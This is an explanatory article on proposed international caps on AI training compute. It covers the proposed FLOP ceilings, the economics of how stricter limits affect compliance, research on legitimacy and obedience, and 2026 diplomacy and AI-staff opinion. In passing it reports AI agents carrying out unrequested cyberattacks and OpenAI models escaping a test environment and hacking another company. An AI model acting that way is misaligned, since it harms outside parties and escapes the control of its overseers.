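# Defection, relocation and hidden training under a compute cap seen as too strict

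## What is a training-compute cap, and when is it seen as too strict?

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed making such a cap the centre of an international agreement on advanced AI, mostly because they fear that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Computation is an attractive thing to limit because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because it comes from expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count. No international cap exists yet. The proposed limits differ a thousandfold, so governments and developers could easily think the chosen one too low. Some of them might then stay out of the agreement, leave it, move their work abroad or continue in secret.

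Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24 FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and the run's length in seconds.

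Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that. Thirty days are about 2.6 million seconds. A thousand H100s running for a month therefore perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

Ten thousand H100s would need three days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the thousand chips would have cost about $31 million. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing power of one H100.

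A cap needs enforcement, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides into three jobs: preventing supervised chips from running forbidden training, steering newly made chips into supervised facilities, and finding existing chips that are undeclared. Most of the drafts also have a middle tier, in which training is legal but needs a licence or a monitor.

### The proposed ceilings

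Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give a numerical limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one ten times higher in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The other two, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Aguirre, would ban training at 10^27 FLOP and require licensing from 10^25 FLOP. The chip counts below use the same assumptions as the calculation above.

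| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 30 days | Models over the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and anything larger |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 10,000 | GPT-4 and anything larger |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000,000 | unknown, possibly the largest of 2026 |
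| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000,000 | unknown, possibly the largest of 2026 |

Firm figures for real models are scarce. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some models, and leading companies have little reason to publish their own figures. The available estimates are still enough to judge the lower ceilings. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were released in 2025, anyone can download them, and neither was the largest model of its day, yet they used four to five times the lowest ceiling of 10^24. Both would fit under a ceiling of 10^25, but GPT-4, released in 2023, would exceed it, since outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10^25. It would be very surprising if the leading models of 2026 had used less than GPT-4.

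Training a model to the 10^27 FLOP ceiling would take about a million H100s running for a month. That is about a twentieth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, so the largest owners could plausibly have reached the ceiling, but there are no firm public figures on whether any has. The two drafts that share this ceiling also limit processing speed, but at different levels. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would forbid more than 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed a run takes over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain most developers long before the total did. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, which would allow a run to reach the total in about four months.

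A ban on training above some level also does not ban running existing models. Under the lowest ceiling, people could keep using today's models, but developers could not train another one of that size.

Two proposals for slowing AI down recur in the debate about strictness, and they take opposite approaches. The first is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone. Further training of an existing model would have its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The drafters set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous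 model. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility; at the rate assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The agreement also restricts research into better training methods. The parties may change the thresholds, but the draft has no schedule for raising them, and MIRI expects the halt to last until researchers have solved the safety problems, potentially for decades.

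Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, sets a ceiling that rises over time. The project, a forecasting nonprofit, published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones (the project thinks they can find 98.5%), and put them all in data centres that each side can audit. Companies then continue training under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s the two countries hold AI at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems for safety research, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. The ceiling limits what models can do rather than the FLOP used to train them. Plan A lets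 the stock of chips grow and holds back progress in algorithms instead, so it is as much an alternative to a compute cap as a version of one. *Additional research for Plan A*, also from the project, acknowledges that a variant that mainly limits compute would be easier to enforce.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are far from adopting either scheme, but the subject, once marginal, is now discussed at summit meetings. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads or founders of the other three leading laboratories endorsed it within nine hours, but saw no similar shift in China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei accepts a form of this argument,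 that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China unless China slows too.

The essay *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses would be the easiest, followed by common testing before release, then a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. A low compute cap belongs near the hard end of this ranking.

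Before Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, experts thought they were unlikely to agree to a slowdown, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. The visit did produce a hotline for reporting AI incidents. At the end of September, American AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal monitoring and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that includes speed limits but called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".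 So even the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down would probably consider MIRI's ceiling too strict.

### Three meanings of "too strict"

People who call a cap too strict may mean that it is mistaken, that it is expensive, or that they do not believe in it. Any of these can be true without the others.

Whether a cap is mistaken depends on the danger level, the amount of training compute at which a model could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows that level, so a cap somewhat below it is not in itself a mistake, just as a bridge's weight limit isn't wrong because the bridge could hold a little more. A cap is stricter than the danger warrants only if the evidence supports a higher one even after a sensible allowance for ignorance, regardless of whether people see it as too strict.

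People can give up a lot under a cap and still think it correct. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement forgoes useful AI, gives away the American lead and imposes losses on industry and financial markets. Huamani and Chan quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in September that safety measures have significant costs and that a slower pace would be well worth them. Conversely, a state with no large AI developers could think a cap absurd and lose very little by signing it.

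Disbelief concerns perceived legitimacy, the belief that a rule and the body that made it deserve to be obeyed. Even people who take the danger seriously can disbelieve in low caps. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi, a commentator who takes the risk of extinction seriously, wrote that several bills and calls for regulation had compute thresholds that were too low. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives a 95% chance of a great future if the plan is done well for ten years, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps alone, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can prefer a harsh cap to nothing and still think it badly designed.

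A correct cap can look absurdly strict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger level with present methods is 10^26 FLOP and that states agree on a cap of 10^24. At signing, the cap is a hundred times lower than it needs to be, and developers can truthfully point to models well above it that have worked for years without disaster. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the danger level would drop to 10^24 in a little over four years, and the cap would be only just low enough. If states could not count on renegotiating it downwards in time, they were right to sign it. In general, all the visible evidence in the early years counts against the cap, and compliance prevents anyone from seeing what larger runs would have done.

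Belief can also change quickly without any change in the proposal. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still holds that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. By September 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was necessary, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. This doesn't make the 2023 letter right, since Amodei's objection was that the extra time would have been wasted. But a treaty signed in 2023 would have needed the cooperation of people who didn't support a slowdown until three years later.

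### What people do about a cap they reject

A state that accepts the agreement is a party, and one that does not is a non-party. Refusing to join is open and breaks no promise. A party can abandon the cap either by withdrawing, which means leaving openly under the agreement's exit rules, or by staying in and secretly running or tolerating training above the cap. Defection covers both, though the other parties learn about a withdrawal at once and may never learn about a secret violation.

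Relocation means that a developer moves training, staff or chips to a non-party to escape the cap, which may be legal if the home country's law applies only within its borders. Leakage is the share of the stopped activity that reappears outside the rule's reach. If a cap stopped 100 large training runs a year among its parties and 30 of them moved to non-party countries, leakage would be 30%. Hidden training is training above the cap that a developer or government conceals from the enforcing authority. One factor in deciding whether to hide training is the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. For example, a one-in-five chance of losing $1 billion is an expected penalty of $200 million.

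All of this differs from lawful adaptation, in which a developer stays under the cap and gets more out of the compute it allows. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Under a bare cap, which limits only training compute, a developer who found something comparable could legally train a much better model at 10^24 FLOP. The developer could also let a finished model compute for longer on each answer, because a training cap does not count that computation. The MIRI agreement also prohibits research that advances frontier AI, so such a discovery would violate it. Under a bare cap, however, inspectors who find a surprisingly capable model in a party's territory cannot conclude from its abilities alone that anyone has cheated.

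## Can a stricter limit produce less compliance?

A lower cap is more expensive for developers to obey, so if the penalty for breaking it stays the same, fewer of them have a financial reason to comply. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly for factories and pollution limits. In their models, a stricter limit can make behaviour worse overall, but only under certain kinds of penalty.

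The standard model descends from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, and it treats fines as one more cost of doing business. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out the simplest version. An inspector visits a firm with probability α and imposes a fine D for any violation, so the expected penalty is α × D. The firm obeys if its cost of compliance, c, is no higher than that:

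c ≤ α × D.

Compliance costs vary between firms, so the compliance rate is the share of firms whose cost c is below α × D. More frequent inspections or bigger fines raise the rate. *Certainty of Punishment* reports that studies of both ordinary crime and regulation support this. A stricter rule tends to lower the rate because it raises c for every firm.

### Viscusi and Zeckhauser's result

In 1979 W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser asked what a regulator should do if it cannot make everyone comply. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, describes this regulator as having a fixed budget and a ceiling on the fines it can impose. It can't hire more inspectors or raise the fine when it tightens a standard, so some firms respond to a tighter standard by no longer trying to meet it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concluded that such a regulator should usually choose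 a milder standard than it would if it could count on full compliance.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a rule tells every firm to cut its pollution by a fraction s, so that s = 0.5 means half and s = 1 means all of it. Complying costs a firm c × s², where c is now a cost factor that differs between firms. The square is there because the easy cuts come first: doubling the cut quadruples the cost. The cost factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the expected penalty is 0.25 for any violation, large or small. A firm complies if

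c × s² ≤ 0.25, which is the same as c ≤ 0.25 / s².

At s = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1, so every firm complies and the average cut is 0.5. At s = 1 it is 0.25, so only the quarter of firms with the lowest compliance costs comply, eliminating their pollution entirely. The other three quarters face the same penalty for any shortfall, so they cut nothing, and the average cut falls to 0.25, half of what it was under the looser limit.

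Up to s = 0.5, tightening the limit only helps, because every firm complies. Beyond that, the regulator gets a little more from each firm that still complies but loses everything from each firm that stops. The losses outweigh the gains here, but might not with a different spread of costs. If nearly all firms could comply cheaply and a few never could, the regulator might reasonably set a strict standard and accept that those few won't comply. Keeping every firm compliant at s = 1 would take an expected penalty of 1, four times the original.

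### Jones's reply

The result depends heavily on the penalty being flat. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that the case for a milder standard depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the violation, and that in American law the expected penalty often does vary. Cohen's account of the argument adds that this can happen even on a fixed budget, since an agency can aim its inspections at the worst offenders and serious violations are easier to spot. Jones concluded from the environmental statutes of the time that agencies short of money should make their standards stricter to compensate, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to set a milder standard.

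To see how the shape matters, keep the same firms but make the expected penalty 0.5 times the shortfall. A firm that cuts its pollution by a, when the rule asks for s, now bears a total cost of

c × a² + 0.5 × (s − a).

The firm keeps cutting pollution as long as the next small cut costs less than the penalty it avoids. That cut costs 2 × c × a per unit and avoids a penalty of 0.5 per unit, so the firm stops at a = 0.25 / c, or at s if it gets there first. A violator's stopping point doesn't depend on s, so tightening the rule raises its penalty without changing its pollution. Heyes calls this a well-known feature of models with proportional penalties. Firms that can still afford to comply cut more, so the average cut rises.

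| Required cut (s) | Flat penalty: share complying | Flat penalty: average cut | Proportional penalty: share complying | Proportional penalty: average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 0.33 | 33% | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.60 |

Under the proportional penalty, the compliance rate falls steadily as the rule tightens, but pollution falls too. A low compliance rate therefore does not by itself mean that a rule has backfired. The flat penalty does better at s = 0.5 because it gives firms no credit for going halfway. If the proportional rate is halved so that no firm ever faces more than 0.25, the average cut still rises with strictness, from 0.30 at s = 0.5 to 0.38 at s = 1. This addresses the possible objection that the proportional penalty has an unfair advantage at s = 1, where a firm that does nothing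 would otherwise face 0.5.

A penalty can also grow faster than the violation. *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (Arguedas, 2008) shows that a tighter limit then makes even violators pollute less, because each extra unit of pollution adds more to their penalty than it did under the looser limit.

### Why a violator might not stop just above the cap

Once a firm has decided to break a rule, the size of the basic fine no longer affects how far it goes. Only the extra penalty for going further does, a principle economists call marginal deterrence.

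For a compute cap, this could matter more than the number of violators. For example, a developer might be choosing whether to train a model at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. After computing costs, the middle run would earn $300 million more than the smallest, and the largest would earn $450 million more than the smallest. The expected penalty for any violation is $200 million.

If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the developer obeys it, because a 10^26 run would bring in only another $150 million and carry $200 million in expected penalties. If the cap is 10^24, obeying means giving up at least $300 million, so the developer breaks it. The expected penalty is $200 million whether it trains at 10^25 or 10^26, so it picks the more profitable 10^26 run, which uses ten times the compute it would have used under the looser cap.

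Now suppose the expected penalty is $200 million for every factor of ten above the cap. The developer trains the same model at 10^25 FLOP under either cap, which is legal under the higher cap but a violation under the lower one.

Flat penalties also discourage people from owning up. Heyes describes models in which a firm's pollution-control machine breaks down and the regulator wants the firm to report it, because a firm that reports must also make the repair. If the fine for the breakdown is too heavy, firms keep quiet and more machines stay broken. Similarly, a coastguard might not want very heavy fines for oil spills, because tanker captains would stop reporting them. A developer that had overshot a compute cap by mistake would also have good reason to say nothing and keep the model if admitting a small excess brought the full punishment.

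### Later theory

Proportional penalties work less well if violators can contest them. Heyes summarizes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm can spend money on lawyers to reduce the fraction of a fine it pays. A tighter standard makes the fine larger, so the firm spends more on lawyers. Because it then expects to pay a smaller fraction of any fine, each further cut in pollution saves it less money, so it cuts less. In this model, relaxing the standard always makes violators cut pollution more, even though the penalty is proportional. Heyes notes that this result depends on the particular functions Kambhu chose, and that in general relaxing the standard could make violators cut more or less. AI developers can afford lawyers, and a government accused of a violation could dispute the evidence for years.

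Arguedas asks what policy would be best if the regulator could choose the standard, the inspections and the fine together, and both inspecting and punishing cost money. The answer is a fairly mild standard that firms obey, with a proportional fine and just enough inspection to secure compliance. This standard allows somewhat more pollution than would be ideal if enforcement were free.

Negotiators are often inclined to set a very low limit because they expect people to exceed it. Arguedas finds that this can make sense when someone else has set the penalties and collecting them costs little. At any given level of pollution, a stricter standard means a larger violation and so a larger fine, which lets the regulator inspect less often. But if the regulator can also design the fine, any strict standard that firms violate can be replaced with a milder one that they obey, with the same pollution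 and lower total costs. By the same reasoning, a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP that in practice held AI developers to 10^25 would be worse than a cap of 10^25 that they obeyed, provided the treaty's negotiators could also set the penalties.

Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, work out how much enforcement a standard needs. The expected penalty has to match the cost of compliance, and each extra dollar spent on inspection raises the chance of detection by less than the one before. Enforcement costs therefore rise faster and faster as the standard tightens, so a government acting in its citizens' interest should choose milder standards if it is poor or its inspectors take bribes. Comparing environmental rules around the world, they found that richer countries have stricter standards and more corrupt countries have milder ones. This is evidence about how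 governments write rules, and it has other possible explanations, such as richer voters caring more about clean air. Still, it points to a difficulty for any international cap, which would apply the same limit to countries whose inspectorates differ enormously.

Boyer, Lewis and Liu, in *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement*, study a case in which firms decide how careful to be and enforcers decide how hard to look. They find that where the law fixes the penalty, the choice of standard can partly substitute for the choice of fine. They also find that imposing the maximum fine can make society worse off when the standard is well chosen. This goes against the simplest reading of Becker, that a big enough fine makes up for almost any shortage of inspectors.

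### What happened when governments tightened real limits

Nobody has tested any of this on a compute cap, but a minimum wage is a legal limit that governments tighten often and by known amounts. *Understanding "Wage Theft"* (Clemens and Strain, 2022) examined increases in American states between 2011 and 2019. Among workers aged 16 to 25, a one-dollar increase in the minimum wage raised average pay by 29 cents an hour and underpayment by 3.6 cents. Across the study's samples, the added underpayment came to roughly 10 to 20% of the wage gains. So a stricter rule did produce more violations, as the model implies, but it still largely achieved its purpose of raising pay. The figures rely on workers' survey reports of their pay, though Clemens and Strain argue that reporting errors can't account for the pattern.

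Advance notice also made a large difference. Some states raise their minimum wage every year in line with inflation, and employers there complied much better than employers facing newly legislated increases, even where the total rise was similar. Compliance had recovered by the end of the period after moderate new increases, but not after large ones. Clemens and Strain suggest that employers need time to reorganize, whereas they can break the law without preparation, by not raising wages.

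More surprisingly, underpayment grew most in the states with relatively strong enforcement. Clemens and Strain think this is because enforcement relies on workers' complaints. A worker will report an employer who could afford the legal wage, but may stay silent if complaining would mean losing the job. A compute cap that relied on whistleblowers inside AI companies could have the same weakness, since a cap low enough to threaten the company also threatens its employees' jobs.

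Changing speed limits, by contrast, had little effect on how fast people drove in the Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (1997). The study measured speeds before and after authorities changed the limit by between 5 and 20 miles per hour on 100 stretches of American road, excluding motorways, and compared them with speeds on 83 stretches where the limit stayed the same. Speeds changed by less than 1.5 miles per hour, so violations rose where the limit came down and fell where it went up. Lowering the limit on these roads did almost nothing to slow drivers, but it didn't lead them to speed up either.

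The closest example of a true reversal is waste oil. Cohen cites an estimate by Sigman that banning the legal disposal of used oil, and requiring people to reuse or recycle it, would significantly increase illegal dumping. Dumping is more hazardous than legal disposal, so the ban could leave the environment worse off. The ban would remove a cheap legal option entirely, which is more drastic than lowering a limit. MIRI's proposed cap is arguably closer to the oil ban than to a speed limit, because it would leave no legal way to train a model as large as those that companies already sell.

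Real people also respond less abruptly than the firms in the worked example. In a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan (2006), where the severity of inspection depended on participants' records, compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. Outside the laboratory, firms often comply even when the expected penalty gives them little reason to comply. Heyes reports that Connecticut's regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 of them, averaging $221, yet official figures showed most American firms complying most of the time. Those figures may overstate compliance, since Cohen mentions a 1979 audit in which only 200 of 921 pollution sources listed as compliant were in fact complying.

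Part of the explanation may be that some managers obey because they think it right. Winston Harrington suggested in 1988 that firms also comply because a violation puts them on a list for closer inspection and heavier fines in future. A firm can then have reason to comply even if compliance costs more than the largest single fine, because it also wants to stay off the list.

### Where AI is different

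The worked example measures a rule by its average effect across many firms. That suits pollution, where one factory's soot adds to another's. But a single model above the danger level might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, in which case the largest run matters far more than the average. Jones's reply is therefore less reassuring, because under a proportional penalty, tightening the rule improves the average but does not change what the worst violator does. If a developer is already over the cap, lowering it would not affect the run most likely to cause a catastrophe. A lower cap could still help by reducing the number of developers working near the danger level.

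Also, only a few developers can train at the frontier. Inspectors can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands of factories, so the fixed budget in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's problem may not be a constraint. Larger runs also need more chips or more time, and if that makes them easier to detect, the expected penalty rises with the size of the violation even when the fine is flat. But AI developers watch each other closely, whereas each firm in the model decides alone. If one company violated the cap, rivals that kept obeying it would fall behind, so several could stop complying at once, even if every developer had complied until then.

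The high stakes make the model fit even less well. Heyes gives several reasons why penalties have an upper limit: legislatures cap them, severe but rare punishments look arbitrary, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Large corporations have also put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, so that little can be seized. If a developer believed that the first superintelligent system would be worth more than everything it currently owns, no fine could outweigh the gain, and enforcement would have to rely on prison, physical prevention or a very high chance of early detection. Governments are even harder to deter, because no court can reliably fine a great power.

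An agreement might therefore punish violators by seizing their chips. If inspectors take only the chips used in the forbidden run, the penalty grows with the size of the cluster. But a thousand chips running for ten months perform as many operations as ten thousand running for one month, so a developer could go further over the cap without risking more chips by training for longer. If inspectors instead take every chip the company owns, the penalty is again the same however far the run exceeds the cap. This would deter a large company from exceeding the cap at all, but would give a company that had already exceeded it no reason to limit the excess.

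Harrington's explanation also implies that very low caps give regulators less leverage over developers. A developer with a profitable legal business has a lot to lose from closer inspection or a suspended licence, but a stricter cap leaves it with less legal business to lose. A company allowed to train new models up to 10^25 FLOP would risk a good deal by cheating, while one that could only keep selling its old models would risk less each year as they went out of date.

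The biggest difference may be that treaty negotiators can choose the cap and the enforcement together, whereas Viscusi and Zeckhauser's regulator had to take its budget and maximum fine as given. The MIRI draft pairs its low cap with tight limits on unmonitored chips, which are far more intrusive than anything the pollution inspectors had. If states funded and accepted that much enforcement, the strict cap could hold. The worry is that they would agree to the low cap and then balk at the inspections, since a lower cap needs more enforcement than a higher one and would be getting less.

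## Do people break rules because they think them unjustified?

The expected-penalty model leaves out what people think of a rule. Under this model, two developers with the same costs and the same risk of detection behave alike, even if one thinks a compute cap prevents catastrophe and the other thinks it pointless. Real people would probably behave differently. Surveys find that people who respect the law and its officials break it somewhat less often, although researchers dispute whether the respect is the cause. Doubts about a rule can also weaken its enforcement, because police, juries and inspectors sometimes refuse to apply punishments they find excessive.

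### How closely respect and obedience go together

The founding work is Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and a random 804 of them again a year later, according to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991). Unlike a single survey, following the same people over time gives some idea of which change came first. Tyler's summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, compares how everyday compliance is influenced by the perceived risk of punishment, the legitimacy of the authorities, and people's moral view of the act itself. Legitimacy and morality both mattered, and Hamilton describes them as the dominant influences. Hamilton also warned that the statistical models behind such findings "are theories, not facts", because several models can often fit the same data.

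Most people think murder is wrong whatever the law says, but few have moral feelings about a limit on training compute. A developer who doesn't believe that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous will see nothing wrong in training one. Apart from fear of punishment, that developer's main reason to comply is respect for the legitimacy of the body that set the limit.

The best source on the size of the effect is *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018), which pooled results from 64 studies. Across 55 samples and 72,237 people, the correlation between legitimacy beliefs and compliance was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population broke some law, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that about 43% of the half who see the law as more legitimate broke it, compared with 57% of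 the other half.

The correlation between legitimacy and compliance was higher, at 0.225, in the seven samples where researchers measured legitimacy first. It fell to 0.19 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. Most of those seven samples consisted of people already in trouble with the law, such as Dutch prisoners and young American offenders. The sample closest to a regulated business was 359 Australian tax offenders, with a correlation of 0.22.

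Nearly all of this evidence concerns respect for police, courts and the law in general. Someone could respect a treaty's inspectors and still think its compute cap foolish, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people would treat a cap they thought unjustified.

### Does the disbelief come first?

People who resent authority might both think badly of the police and break more laws, without either causing the other. Walters has suggested that questionnaires on legitimacy may just measure the opposite of hostility to authority. Planning to break a rule can also lead people to think it unjustified. In a 1988 American survey, people who had heard of a friend paying more tax than they owed were more willing to cheat on their own taxes, but people who already planned to cheat may have been quicker to believe such stories.

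Tyler's theory holds that fair treatment by officials makes the law seem more legitimate, which makes people obey it. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, found many associations between these steps but no good evidence that treating people more fairly makes them more likely to obey. They first made this objection in 2017, and Tyler replied that year. Their objection is broader than the lack of randomised experiments, which some readers took to be the complaint. They argue that people form their view of the law over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few polite encounters with the police are unlikely to alter it much. *The limits of procedural justice* also finds convincing evidence of association but little of causation.

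Nadler's *Flouting the Law* (2005) tested whether learning about one unjust law makes people more willing to break others. In the first experiment, 98 students read news stories that made laws on property seizure, taxes and landlords' searches look either fair or unfair. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they estimated how likely they were to commit eight minor offences, such as parking illegally or copying software. Students who had read the unfair versions rated themselves 0.41 standard deviations more likely to offend, so the average student in that group gave a higher estimate than about two-thirds of the other group. This is a small to medium effect, and the experiment measured only stated intentions.

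Nadler then measured something closer to behaviour. Participants read about a real case in which a young man walked away while his friend attacked a child, who was then murdered. Some read that the man went to prison for a year, and others read that he went unpunished. All of them then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and would get a mandatory life sentence if convicted. The judge told them to follow the law, so voting to acquit meant defying that instruction.

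| Mock jurors | Acquitted after an unjust outcome | Acquitted with no earlier case | Acquitted after a just outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 students | 43% | 40% | 41% |
| 149 adults, recruited online | 39% | 24% | 16% |

The students showed no overall effect, because women behaved as Nadler expected and men did the reverse. The adults who read about an unjust outcome differed clearly from those who read about a just one, by 23 percentage points. But neither group differed reliably from adults who had read no earlier case, so the gap may have arisen because injustice encouraged defiance or because justice discouraged it.

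Later experiments are more direct. In *Moral Spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler found that people exposed to an outcome that violated their moral standards were more likely to cheat on a task than people who were merely angry. Posch used a Scottish randomised trial and several experiments to test Tyler's chain, and found that fair treatment affects how legitimate people think the police are. But a review that Walters and Bolger cite found that police programmes designed to raise legitimacy improved compliance and cooperation without improving beliefs about legitimacy, so something else apparently made people comply.

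Thinking a rule unjustified probably causes some rule-breaking, but no one has a good estimate of how much. Nagin and Telep's doubts apply less to a compute cap than to ordinary crime, because they mainly concern theft and violence, which nearly everyone already accepts should be illegal. A new technical limit would not have that acceptance. Nadler's experiments test whether one bad law lowers respect for unrelated laws, which is a stronger claim than that people disobey the rules they reject. Older surveys that Nadler cites found that people who thought an offence less wrong were more likely to admit committing it.

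### When enforcers think a rule too harsh

In *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that severe penalties can undermine enforcement. His examples include drunk driving, domestic violence and date rape, in periods when many people condemned them less than legislators did. Police officers and jurors feel a duty to enforce a new, severe law but are somewhat reluctant to ruin a person over conduct that seems fairly normal. If the punishment far exceeds what they think is deserved, their reluctance outweighs their sense of duty, so police make fewer arrests and juries convict less often. People who notice this conclude that the conduct can't be so bad. With a milder penalty, police and jurors come to enforce the law routinely, and condemnation of the conduct may grow until people accept a tougher law.

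Such reluctance adds a third factor to the expected penalty: the chance that officials punish a violation they have detected. Suppose inspectors detect half of all violations and officials impose a $500 million fine in 80% of the cases they detect. The expected penalty is

0.5 × 0.8 × $500 million = $200 million.

If lawmakers double the fine and officials are then willing to impose it in only 30% of cases, the expected penalty falls to $150 million. Doubling a fine lowers the expected penalty only if it cuts officials' willingness to impose it by more than half, which is a large drop.

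Among Nadler's mock jurors, 24% of the adults and 40% of the students refused to convict a plainly guilty man who faced a life sentence, even with no earlier case to upset them. The life sentence may not explain every refusal, because there was no comparison trial with a lighter one. Most participants still voted to convict, but real juries usually have to be unanimous. If each of twelve jurors had an independent 24% chance of refusing, only about 4% of juries would convict on the first ballot. Deliberation would win over many of the dissenters. The same calculation would apply to a treaty body that needed every member's consent to punish a violation.

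A low cap could trigger this reluctance even with moderate penalties. In Kahan's account, enforcers compare the punishment with how bad they think the conduct is, so a moderate fine seems harsh to them if they think the training run was harmless.

### What AI staff say about limits

Petitions and public comments are the best recent evidence of what AI staff think, though they are a poor substitute for a representative poll. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved that day shows 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026), and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed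 it. A week before the letter was published, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company.

Many people who build these systems would welcome some kind of limit, but the letter asks for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The signatories' published comments vary more than that. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces one from Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promises to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". A critic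 might describe MIRI's cap in roughly those terms. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter plays down the danger.

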